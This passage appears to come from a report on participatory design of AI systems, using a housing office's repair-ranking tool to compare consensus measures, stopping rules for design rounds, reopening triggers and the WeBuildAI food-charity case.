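| No heating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Damp | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Broken lift | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Dripping tap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

The average total is 12.5, so S is 89 and W is 12 × 89 / (25 × 60), or about 0.71, which suggests fairly strong agreement. If we take the dripping tap off the list, W falls to 0.28, even though the tenants' disagreement about the three serious faults hasn't changed. An office that wanted a high score could get one by adding a few trivial faults that everyone would put last.

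### Support within each group

Cross-group measures start by calculating support separately for each group. The simplest takes the lowest figure, which is 20% for Proposal A and 70% for Proposal B. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) reported its results similarly. Its policy guidelines had 75–81% support among the US public overall, and at least 70–75% in every group it examined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party.

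Polis, an online tool for large public discussions, multiplies the groups' support together instead. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, calculate

(number who agree + 1) / (number of votes + 2),

then multiply the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one-half before anyone has voted and keep a few early votes from pushing it to an extreme. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the same formula.

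If tenants and landlords are the two groups, Proposal A scores 77/82 × 5/22, or about 0.21. Proposal B scores 57/82 × 15/22, or about 0.47.

| Measure | Proposal A | Proposal B | Which does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled agreement | 80% | 70% | A |
| Interquartile range (lower is better) | 0 | 3 | A |
| Lowest support in any group | 20% | 70% | B |
| Polis score | 0.21 | 0.47 | B |

A Polis score is useful for ranking statements within one discussion, but it is not a percentage. If we ignore the added 1 and 2, a statement with 70% support in every group would score 0.49 with two groups and 0.24 with four. A fixed pass mark would therefore be harder to reach with each additional group the software found.

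The lowest-support measure and the Polis score usually rank proposals the same way, but not always. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and a total of 60 supporters. Suppose the larger group is tenants and the smaller one is landlords. If 42 tenants and 18 landlords support a proposal, support is 60% in each group and the Polis score, which is the product of the two, is 0.36. If 30 tenants and all 30 landlords support it, the product rises to 0.43, even though most tenants don't support it. This happens because, for a fixed number of supporters, the product is highest when each group contains the same number of them, while the lowest-support measure is highest when the same proportion of each group supports the proposal.

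Both measures also give small groups a lot of power. If a proposal needs at least half of each group, 11 landlords can block it whatever the 80 tenants think. This veto makes sense in peace talks, where an agreement that one side rejects is not worth much. It is harder to defend when the smaller group is mainly protecting its money. Proposal B divides tenants and landlords less than Proposal A, but it could still be the worse rule for a family in a neglected block that has just been sold.

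### Drawing the groups

The cross-group results above depend on dividing people into tenants and landlords. The ombudsman could instead have divided the same 100 people into two districts, each with 40 tenants and 10 landlords. If each proposal's supporters were spread evenly between the districts, Proposal A would have 80% support in both and a Polis score of about 0.62, while Proposal B would have 70% support in both and a score of about 0.48. A would then win on every measure, even though nobody had changed their vote.

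Polis uses software to form the groups, so nobody has to choose them by hand. According to Small and colleagues, it places people on a two-dimensional map based on how they voted, then uses a clustering algorithm to divide them into two to five opinion groups. This can reveal a division nobody had thought of, such as between people who trust the ranking software and people who don't. But the groups may mix tenants with landlords, so a high score would not show that most landlords agreed. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to find the groups.

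Blair and colleagues show how much the result can depend on the division. They applied Polis's method to a survey from the 2007 French presidential election in which people could approve of several candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the highest approval of the leading candidates at 47%, and his supporters were spread across the political spectrum, but the method ranked him 11th out of 12.

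Their alternative uses many divisions instead of one. For each statement in the discussion, they split people into those who agreed with it and those who didn't, measure how well the proposal does on both sides, and average the results. They tried two ways of scoring each split, and Bayrou came first on both. The first takes the lower of the two approval rates. The second is equivalent to adding up how often each pair of the proposal's supporters disagree on other things, so a proposal does well if people who rarely agree both support it.

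Averaging is also less sensitive to missing votes. Blair and colleagues deleted votes from the French data and checked how closely each method reproduced its original ranking. The Polis rankings became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half of the votes remained, while the averaged rankings stayed close to the originals. In the public Polis datasets they examined, the typical discussion had only about 15% of all possible votes. This is a good reason to prefer the averaged scores, but they still depend on which statements people vote on. Ten statements about parking would produce ten divisions over parking, each counting as much as a division over damp.

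### Writing the proposals

Participants in Polis can write their own statements, which gives the organiser less control than a fixed questionnaire would. But moderators can add opening statements and remove ones they consider off-topic or abusive. If the housing office moderated the discussion, it could remove "The city should not use this software" as off-topic, and measuring agreement on the remaining statements would not reveal the omission.

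Organisers could also get a high score by using vague statements. Almost anyone could support "Put the most urgent repairs first", because it leaves open whether damp is more urgent than a broken lift. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vague statements win broader support.

One way to measure a statement's vagueness is to ask a range of raters how it applies to specific cases. For "Put the most urgent repairs first", they might judge whether a caseworker may deal with a damp bedroom before a broken lift. If *x* is the average judgment that the statement permits a case, from 0 to 1, disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*). This is 0 if everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 if they split evenly. The vagueness score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

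Dong and colleagues applied this to four Polis discussions, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria. They compared each statement's vagueness with its approval rate in whichever of the two opinion groups approved of it less. They had expected vaguer statements to attract more support across groups, but found no stable positive relationship in any discussion.

In a British experiment, an AI system wrote statements for small groups that disagreed about a political question. As the statements became vaguer, fewer people strongly agreed, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little. This fits Schifano and Niederberger's report that longer and more abstract statements lead Delphi experts to give more moderate ratings.

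The results are reassuring but not conclusive. Dong and colleagues used language models as raters for these datasets, and had checked the models' ratings against people's only on university speech policies, where the correlation was a moderate 0.48. The study is also observational, so other differences between the statements may have affected the results. Even if vagueness doesn't raise the score, it can cause trouble later, when caseworkers have to decide what "urgent" means. The office should test each proposal on a few real complaints before the vote.

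### Counting silence

Suppose the six landlords who don't support Proposal B never reply. Support would then be 100% (14 of 14) among landlords who voted, but still 70% among all landlords. B's Polis score would rise from 0.47 to 0.65. If the six pressed "pass" instead, the score would stay at 0.47. Polis counts a pass as a vote, so a landlord who isn't sure lowers the score as much as one who is against.

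People who drop out cause the same problem. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, a Delphi study with a 70% threshold, began with 16 experts, so 12 had to agree on an item. Only 11 took part in the second round, so eight (73%) were enough, even though that was half of the original panel.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. The data came from 100 small groups who used an online chat to discuss a logic puzzle about which of four cards you need to turn over to test a rule. Shao counted a group as reaching full consensus if all its members ended with the same answer, then tried four ways of deciding whose answers to include.

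| Whose answers count | Groups included | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded answer, even if they never spoke | 100 | 24.0% |
| Only answers that members actually submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted at least one message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Only groups in which every member posted | 45 | 51.1% |

About a fifth of the participants never posted. When a silent member's earlier answer was counted and differed from everyone else's, the group had not reached consensus. Leaving silent members out more than doubled the consensus rate. Neither choice is obviously right, because a silent person may have changed their mind, kept their original view or stopped paying attention. An organiser could ask silent members for their current view, and should report both rates if they don't answer.

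Shao also replayed the discussions with language models, starting each simulated participant from the answer a real participant had given before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51.1% reached full consensus, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups with the model in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, but the comparison planned in advance, which used all 100 groups, showed a larger gap.

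Simulated groups do not always agree too much. In a much smaller test based on 20 students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the simulated groups' views converged less than the students' had. A dispute over repairs is probably more like that discussion than like a logic puzzle, since it has no single correct answer. So the housing office could not correct a simulated tenant panel's consensus score by subtracting a fixed amount.

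### Three or more options

So far people have voted on each proposal separately. New problems appear when they have to rank several options against one another. Suppose 100 tenants rank three ways of ordering repairs:

| Tenants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Damp first | Lifts first | Oldest report first |
| 33 | Lifts first | Oldest report first | Damp first |
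| 32 | Oldest report first | Damp first | Lifts first |

Tenants prefer damp to lifts by 67 to 33, lifts to the oldest report by 68 to 32, and the oldest report to damp by 65 to 35. Whichever option the office chooses, about two-thirds of the tenants would prefer the same alternative.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting method based on rankings can escape every difficulty of this kind. With three or more options, a method for turning people's rankings into a group ranking cannot meet all four of these conditions:

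- It produces a consistent group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting can work well if tenants' views fall along a single scale, as they might on how much weight to give a building's record. But no voting formula meets all of Arrow's conditions in every case, so someone has to decide which condition matters least.

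The theorem doesn't apply when people approve or reject each option separately, because they aren't ranking the options. But people's approval often depends on what else is on the list, so whoever writes the list can still influence the result. For example, a tenant might approve of "oldest report first" if the only alternative is the current backlog, but reject it once "damp first" is available.

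*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies voting theory to the AI system itself, which it describes as a function, Y = f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ). In the repair project, X would be the morning's complaints, each P would be one stakeholder's stated preferences, and Y would be the ranked list. For any set of complaints, the software works like a voting method because it turns people's preferences into one result.

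This makes it possible to test whether participation changed the software. The office could run last winter's complaints through the tool with and without the tenants' preferences. If the two rankings were always the same, the tenants would have had no effect, however strongly they had agreed in the workshop. Bachmann and colleagues also propose counting how often people get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying out, which can happen under some voting methods. They point out that equal treatment is not enough, because a system that ignores everyone also treats everyone equally.

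They have not yet tried these tests on a real system, and they leave open who the stakeholders are and how much weight each should get. Still, comparing the two lists seems well worth doing because it measures what the tenants' agreement achieved, which none of the consensus scores can do.

### Good reasoning and agreement

A group can agree completely and be wrong. Counting every member's last recorded answer, Shao found that 24 of the 100 human groups had reached full consensus, 11 on the correct answer and 13 on a wrong one. When Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with ordinary words, the reasoning model's groups agreed almost every time, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer.

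A score also can't show whose view prevailed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had mixed groups of people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. Groups with 12.5% agents reached about as much agreement as groups with 75%. But where there were few agents, they mostly adopted the people's descriptions, which used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while in groups with many agents, people moved towards the agents' language of triangles and squares. A housing office could check whose view prevailed by comparing the final proposal with what tenants, caseworkers and the vendor each wanted at the start.

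Some researchers therefore measure the quality of a discussion separately from the amount of agreement. For the Discourse Quality Index, trained coders rate speeches on criteria such as whether the speaker gives reasons, shows respect and appeals to the common good. The last criterion is open to Young's objection, since a tenant who describes a child's asthma may get a lower rating than a landlord who talks about the city's housing supply.

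The *Deliberative Reason Index*, developed by Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri, looks at whether people's preferences fit their reasons:

1. Participants rate a set of statements about the issue, covering both values and beliefs, and rank the options.
2. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are.
3. The closer these two figures are across all the pairs, the higher the index.

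After a good discussion, the more similar two people's reasons are, the more similar their preferences should be. Suppose two tenants both think that damp is dangerous and that old repair orders predict future neglect. If one favours Proposal A and the other favours Proposal B, one of them may have misunderstood a proposal or be following a slogan.

The index can therefore be high when people disagree sharply, as long as they also disagree about the reasons. This makes it useful alongside a consensus score, especially for a group that aims at meta-consensus. But it doesn't measure whether the reasons are true. If the office gave everyone the same misleading figures about damp, the tenants could reason consistently from them and the index could still rise. Researchers also have to choose the statements, so they can miss a reason that matters to participants.

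### Choosing the measure before the vote

The repair vote shows why the ombudsman should choose the measure in advance. Once the votes are in, someone who prefers Proposal A can call for a 75% pooled threshold, and someone who prefers B can argue that only support in every group counts, both with respectable precedents. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports that 88.9% of authors in one review had defined consensus in advance, compared with between 43% and 47% in three others.

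Besides the percentage, the ombudsman's rule should specify the groups, how to treat people who abstain or don't reply, and what happens if two proposals pass or none does. It should also account for small groups. The Norwegian nursing study expects about 20 experts and says that this is too few for meaningful comparisons between subgroups. With only three wheelchair users on the tenants' panel, one person's vote would move the group's support by 33 percentage points, so reading their objections would be more useful than calculating a score.

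Participants could help set the threshold. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using medians when stakeholders disagree about the numerical standards an AI system must meet, and the same method would work here. If five representatives proposed 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%, the threshold would be 70%. The representative who proposed 80% could not raise the threshold by asking for 100% instead.

One argument against announcing a threshold is that people may vote with it in mind. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment in which experts were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when they learned that agreement was above 75%. Some experts may also agree just to end the survey. The ombudsman can reduce this pressure by publishing the rule but keeping running totals private until voting closes. Between votes, participants could see one another's reasons without the percentages.

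A more serious objection is that a measure chosen in advance may turn out to be bad. The ombudsman might divide people into tenants and landlords, then discover that opinions differ by district instead. The ombudsman should then report the planned result first, followed by the new analysis, and say that the new analysis was added later. If Proposal B passed under the published rule but every wheelchair user opposed it, the ombudsman would have good reason to reopen the discussion, but not to announce that B had failed.

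## When have there been enough design rounds?

A *design round* is one cycle of showing participants a proposal or prototype, collecting their responses and revising it. A *stopping rule* is the test for when to stop holding rounds. The repair project could stop after a set number of rounds, when the tool meets its written requirements, when participants raise little new, when their answers stop changing, or when they approve the design. These rules can conflict. For example, the housing office might finish its three planned workshops while tenants are still finding faults in the ranking.

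### A set number of rounds

Over 70% of Delphi studies set the number of rounds in advance, according to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a review that considers three rounds ideal. A fixed number is easy to budget for, and tenants know before they join how many evenings the process will take. Fixing the number also prevents the office from stopping after a friendly workshop or adding another after a hostile one. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* recommends setting the stopping conditions before collecting any data, so that researchers don't make arbitrary decisions during the study.

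The weakness of fixing the number of rounds in advance is that the number doesn't depend on how the design is going. If the third and last workshop shows that the tool loses complaints sent by text message, the vendor would fix the fault without showing anyone the result. As Nielsen points out in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (2000), a redesign may not solve the original problem, and it may create new ones. The office should therefore plan a final round in which participants check the finished version, and keep some money back in case they find something serious.

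### Meeting the requirements

Under ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design, a team evaluates each version against the users' requirements and repeats the work until the design meets them. Requirements for the repair tool might include that a caseworker can overrule the ranking in under a minute and that no home without heating drops out of the top 50 in winter, both of which an outsider could check.

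But this rule covers only the requirements somebody thought to write down. If none of them mentions shared buildings, the tool can pass every test without accounting for the neighbour below a leak. Participants therefore need to be able to add requirements between rounds, so the office can't know at the start how many rounds it will need.

### How many problems will five people find?

Usability researchers have tried to estimate how many problems a round of testing misses. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used results from user tests of five interfaces and expert reviews of six others. If a problem has probability *p* of coming up with any one user, the probability that it stays hidden from that user is 1 − *p*, and the probability that it stays hidden from all *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of problems that *n* users reveal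 is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The average *p* was 0.31, so five users would reveal 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84% of the problems. This *discovery curve* rises quickly and then flattens, which is why designers often say that five users are enough. Nielsen recommended spending a budget for 15 users on three rounds of five, so that designers could use the second round to test the fixes made after the first and find most of the problems the first had missed.

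*p* varied widely around the average, from 0.12 to 0.58. The lowest figure came from an office software package, for which five users would have revealed only 47% of the problems. Fifteen people tested it and ran into 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one person. When so many problems come up only once, there are probably others that haven't come up at all. The repair project could make the same check by counting how many of the concerns on its list were raised by only one tenant each.

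Groups of the same size also differ in how many problems they find. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 users and then drew random groups from them. Some groups of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. A team that tests with one group of five can't tell whether it found nearly all the problems or only about half.

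Counting problems also gives little indication of how serious they are. In *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, Woolrych and Cockton (2001) re-examined their own data and found that the formula held for simple counts but could be highly misleading once they considered the problems' frequency and severity. In the repair project, the most serious faults may affect only a few people. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one tenant affected by a particular fault, assuming that anyone affected will mention it.

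| Tenants affected by the fault | 5 tenants | 15 tenants | 37 tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 98% |
| 5% (one in 20) | 23% | 54% | 85% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 31% |
| 5%, but the invitation reaches none of them | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a fault affects one tenant in 20, a group of five has a 23% chance of including someone who has experienced it. Raising that chance to 85% takes about 37 tenants. The figures for 15 tenants assume 15 different people. If the same five tenants come to all three workshops, the chance stays at 23%. Returning tenants are still useful because they can tell whether the office acted on what they said last time, so each round should probably include both returning tenants and newcomers.

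### Saturation

Participants also bring up fears, reasons and conflicts, which are harder to count than faults in an interface. Researchers who interview people about such things often stop at *saturation*, when further participants or rounds bring up little new.

Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006), in *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, tracked when new themes appeared in 60 interviews with women at high risk of HIV, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria. The first six Ghanaian interviews produced 73% of the 109 themes from that country, and the first 12 produced 92%. The Nigerian interviews added only five more. Two of those five were for a distinct subgroup, women on a college campus who did sex work but did not usually describe it that way. The study's claim was limited to fairly similar people answering the same questions, though other researchers have often cited it as proof that 12 interviews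 are enough.

Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, turned the idea into a calculation that a team can do as it goes along. Here is their example:

1. Count the different themes in the first four interviews. There are 37.
2. Count the new themes in the next two interviews. There are seven, which is 19% of 37.
3. Move along by one interview and repeat. Interviews 6 and 7 add four themes (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%).
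4. Stop when the figure is no higher than a threshold chosen beforehand, in this case 5%.

They tested the method on three real sets of interviews, drawing 10,000 random samples from each. In the two more uniform sets, the 5% rule typically signalled saturation after six to eight interviews, when about 80% of all the themes had come up. In the most varied set, from Kenya and South Africa, it took eight to 12 interviews, and only 62–71% of the themes had come up. So a team that uses the rule with a varied group may stop when about a third of the themes are still missing. A stricter rule that allowed no new themes raised the share found in that set only slightly, to 69–76%.

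In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke object to using saturation at all in research that depends on interpretation. They argue that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, rather than finding them in the interviews, so new meanings are always possible and the decision to stop is always a judgement. They suspect that researchers often claim saturation afterwards to justify a sample size they had chosen for practical reasons. Some researchers told them that they use the term only because reviewers and editors demand it. A certifier who simply asked whether a project had reached saturation would probably also get claims made to satisfy the requirement.

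The objection is weaker for concrete faults, such as a tool losing text messages, because identifying them takes little interpretation. But Braun and Clarke also point out that saturation is almost inevitable if the themes come from the interviewer's own questions, and this applies to design workshops too. An office that asks only about the layout of the complaints form at every workshop will soon hear nothing new, but it won't have learned whether tenants want software to rank their repairs.

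### Problems that nobody in the room has

The last row of the table above shows a more serious weakness. If nobody the office invites has a particular problem, *p* is zero and no number of rounds will reveal it. Suppose the office recruits only tenants who reported a fault in the past year. They may run out of new concerns by the fourth workshop. The record will then show saturation, even though the office has not heard from tenants too frightened of their landlord to report anything.

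Inviting a narrow group of people can make the process look finished sooner, because similar people start repeating one another's concerns earlier. An auditor who looked only at the falling number of new concerns could therefore rate a badly recruited project above a well recruited one.

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, the sociologists who introduced the concept of saturation in 1967, wrote that once one category is saturated, the researcher should "go on to new groups" (quoted in Guest, Bunce and Johnson). In the repair project, once the workshops stopped producing anything new, the ombudsman could recruit a few people from groups that hadn't taken part, and the office could hold one more round with them. If they raised several serious concerns, the office would have to continue the workshops.

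### Answers that stop changing

Delphi researchers often look for *stability*, meaning that people give much the same answers in successive rounds. Answers can be stable even when people disagree. Suppose 12 of the 20 tenants on the panel want damp ranked first and eight want lifts ranked first, and nobody changes their mind after hearing the others' reasons. Another round of the same discussion is unlikely to help, so the panel should vote or let someone decide, and record the disagreement. Von der Gracht (2012) notes in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* that consensus isn't the aim of the Delphi technique.

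It helps to name such endings in advance. *The process of replication target selection in psychology* listed several beforehand, including "concluded with incomplete consensus" and "concluded with unsuccessful recruitment", which applied if fewer than six people had joined after three months. The repair project could adopt both, and the second would stop the office from presenting an almost empty workshop as a successful one.

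People can also agree before their answers are stable. Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, ran a three-round Delphi study. In the second round, everyone chose "agree" for one statement, but in the third, 25% strongly agreed, 67% agreed and 8% had no opinion. The change was small, but if the study had ended a round earlier, it would have reported unanimous agreement.

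Some studies therefore require both agreement and stability. *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum* requires 80% agreement and, from the second round on, no statistically significant change since the previous round on McNemar's test. This is a weak test of stability for a small panel. If five of the 20 tenants switched from opposing a feature to supporting it and nobody switched the other way, the exact version of the test would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The answers would count as stable even though a quarter of the panel had switched. Reporting how many people changed their answers and why would be more informative.

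### Approval by participants

Under all the rules so far, someone other than the participants can decide that the design rounds are over. The office could instead ask participants to approve the design, and it would hold another round if they refused. This gives participants real power over the timetable, much like the review rule that residents won in Arnstein's Philadelphia example.

Sign-off is less reliable as evidence that the design is good. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* warns that if the rounds go on indefinitely, frustrated participants may agree just to end them. People who disliked the plan may also have left already, as in Malmö. The tenants who remain can only approve what they have seen, which may be a prototype sorting 30 invented complaints rather than the finished tool handling real ones. The office should record which version the tenants approved and how many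 refused or didn't answer, including those who had stopped coming.

### The costs of going on and of stopping early

If 20 tenants each spend three hours on a workshop, including travel, every round takes 60 hours of their time, often unpaid. One participant in the workshops behind Mushkani, Berard and colleagues' *Co-Producing AI* (2025) said that monthly meetings were sustainable only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Further rounds also delay the new ranking. If it is better than the old one, tenants in dangerous homes wait longer while the panel discusses improvements.

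*Development of a Core Set of Nursing-Sensitive Patient Outcomes*, a Delphi study that stopped after two rounds, cites research finding that rounds beyond the second or third add little consensus and increase the burden on participants. This finding applies only partly to design rounds, because a Delphi panel usually answers much the same questions again, while a design panel sees a product that has changed and may have new faults.

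Stopping too early harms the tenants, while the office pays for any further round, so the office will tend to stop too soon. In a city with 4,000 tenants, a fault that affects one in 20 would affect 200 of them, and some might not know that the software was the reason they were still waiting.

Nielsen and Landauer suggest testing more users until the next test would cost more than the problems it would reveal are worth. For a medium-large project, they assumed that each user cost $1,000 to test and each problem found was worth $15,000. On those figures, testing up to 15 users was worthwhile, although about three gave the best return per dollar. If each redesign also cost $20,000, about seven users gave the best return. An office with an expensive vendor should therefore hear from more people before each redesign. But the calculation gives every problem the same value, whether it is a confusing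 button or a home left without heating. An office that uses it and counts only its own savings will also stop too early.

### Who should be able to stop?

The organisers usually decide when to stop. In *SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding clinical trials*, a plan for developing guidance on clinical trials, the project's executive committee decides when to end the Delphi survey and whether a third round is likely to add anything. That seems reasonable for a survey of experts, but it is riskier in the repair project, where the office has a launch date to meet and a vendor to pay.

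Giving participants sole control would not solve this, because tired tenants might stop too early and the landlords' association could ask for round after round to delay the tool. It would be better to divide the power:

- The office can propose stopping, but the ombudsman has to confirm that the project has met the published rule.
- Any three participants can ask for another round if they name an unanswered problem or a missing group.
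- The ombudsman rules on the request within two weeks and publishes the reasons.
- The office pays for any extra round, including participants' time.

Requiring a specific reason would make it harder to use requests just to cause delay. As with appeals, the disputed feature could stay off while the ombudsman considered a request. The office could launch the rest of the tool in one district, as long as caseworkers could go back to the old system.

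### When to reopen the process

Even a good decision to stop applies only to the system that participants examined. An AI system can change a great deal without anyone redesigning it. If the vendor retrains the repair tool on last winter's complaints, the tool may learn that caseworkers rarely visited certain estates and rank them lower. The office may also find new uses for the ranking. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* recommends that usability testers start over if the users or their tasks change, and the same reasoning applies to design rounds.

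*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that AI systems are never finished and that each update or expansion requires a decision about governance. It warns that even highly participatory processes often end at launch, when control returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. It describes a voice-based crisis reporting system in Malawi, still in development, in which community councils are to oversee data practices, model updates and deployment. Travel, translation and payments to participants there already cost more than a typical AI development budget.

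Mushkani and colleagues propose participation in five phases, from framing the problem to maintaining the system, with community veto rights and shared checkpoints. They say each project team should ask how long a model remains valid, what triggers a rollback or redesign, and how to renew people's consent when the system's functions change. These are the right questions, but the proposal mostly leaves the answers to each team. It is also untested, and the 20 people in its workshops were researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates, not lay citizens.

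The repair project could answer those questions by agreeing on triggers before launch:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model or replaces a component | The office runs a fixed set of old complaints through both versions and shows the panel any large changes in rank |
| Waiting times rise sharply for one group of tenants | The panel meets within a month, and the office can go back to the previous version |
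| The office wants a new use, such as choosing which landlords to prosecute | The ombudsman draws up a new list of stakeholders, and new design rounds take place before the new use begins |
| Two years pass | Approval expires unless a new panel renews it |

The size of the response has to depend on the size of the change, because a vendor may update a model every month and no panel could meet that often. The ombudsman should define a "large change" in advance, for the same reasons that a consensus threshold should be set in advance.

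Someone also has to notice that a trigger has occurred. The vendor may be the only one who knows it has retrained the model, so its contract should require it to tell the ombudsman. The office can spot longer waits for disabled tenants only if it records who is disabled, which some tenants may not want. The expiry date doesn't depend on such information, so the tool would still return to a panel if everyone missed the other triggers.

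## How have AI projects settled these questions?

Three AI projects have published enough detail to show who chose the participants, what counted as agreement, what ended the process, who checked it and what changed in the system. The first built software for a food charity in Pittsburgh. In the second, about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for an Anthropic model. In the third, OpenAI asked people in 19 countries how its models should answer difficult questions.

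### A food charity's matching software

When a shop has food that is about to expire, it can call the charity 412 Food Rescue. A staff dispatcher picks a shelter, food pantry or other organisation to receive the food, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations, and 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the food. The charity wanted software to recommend recipients. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe spending a year designing it with 23 participants from four groups: the charity's staff, food donors, volunteers and recipient organisations.

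The hardest choice was whether to send food where it was most needed or to the nearest organisation. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so choosing the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time but can leave poorer districts with less.

The charity emailed its contact list. The researchers answered people in the order they replied, asked about their backgrounds to keep some variety, and limited the size of each group. All three employees who oversaw the matching took part. Nobody invited the people who eat the food, because Lee and colleagues reasoned that they knew little about how deliveries worked, that staff at the recipient organisations could speak for them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. These reasons are understandable for a first trial, but the people who go without when food goes elsewhere had no direct say in where it went.

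Each participant helped to build a model of their own preferences:

1. The researchers chose eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and how long ago an organisation had last received food. They took these from earlier interviews with stakeholders, keeping the ones that came up most often and had reliable data.
2. The software showed the participant 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary organisations and asked which should get a donation.
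3. It used the answers to estimate how much weight the participant gave to each factor. An organisation's score is each factor multiplied by its weight, all added together.
4. Participants who stayed in the study could also write their own scoring rules. They then compared the two models and chose the one that represented them better.

Ten of the 15 participants who got that far chose the model that the software had learned, and five chose their own rules.

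Writing rules and comparing pairs could bring out different views from the same person. One employee's own rules favoured poorer areas, but when she compared pairs she thought of her daily work and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model as more practical. Another participant's own rules predicted only 76% of his answers, against 90% for the learned model, but he kept his rules because he thought policy should follow from principles. A housing office that asked tenants to compare pairs of complaints might therefore get a different ranking from one that asked the same tenants to write rules.

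For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the software combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*. With *m* organisations, the first in each ranking gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The organisation with the most points goes to the top of the list.

In *WeBuildAI*, the researchers asked 15 participants how to divide voting power among the groups and averaged their answers. The staff received 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The members of each group shared its votes equally, so each of the three employees had about five times as much voting power as each of the eight recipient organisations.

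An invented example shows how much this can matter. The software has to choose between a nearby pantry, a shelter in a poorer and more distant area, and a third organisation that everyone ranks last.

| Group | Votes | Models | Points for the pantry | Points for the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 3 | 92 (first choice) | 46 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 24 | 48 (first choice) |
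| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 19 | 38 (first choice) |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 22 (first choice) | 11 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 157 | 143 |

The pantry wins. With one vote per model, the shelter would have won by 37 points to 32.

Thirteen of the 15 participants gave the charity's staff the largest share of the voting power, because the staff ran the operation and knew the most about it. Asking participants is much better than letting the charity set its own voting power. But the participants included the charity's employees, and almost all the others were recruited through its mailing list.

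The project had no consensus rule and didn't need one to produce a ranking, because the Borda rule gives a result however much people disagree. The software shows dispatchers how each group ranked each organisation, so they can see the disagreements. One volunteer found that the staff put much less weight than she did on poverty, income and access to food. She still considered the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less.

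The process ended when participants had finished a planned series of sessions. Eight of the 23 stopped early because their jobs or schedules changed, so they missed the session in which the others checked how well their own models represented them. The final algorithm still used votes from the models of those eight.

The researchers checked the result themselves by running the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. It shared the food more evenly than the dispatchers had, with a Gini index of 42 instead of 68, where 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all. It also sent more food to poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

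These results are encouraging, but they don't show that participation caused them. The researchers compared their algorithm with the dispatchers and with random choice, but not with an algorithm designed without participants. The dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had used recently, so almost any software that considered all the organisations would probably have spread the food more evenly. Random choice had a Gini index of only 32.

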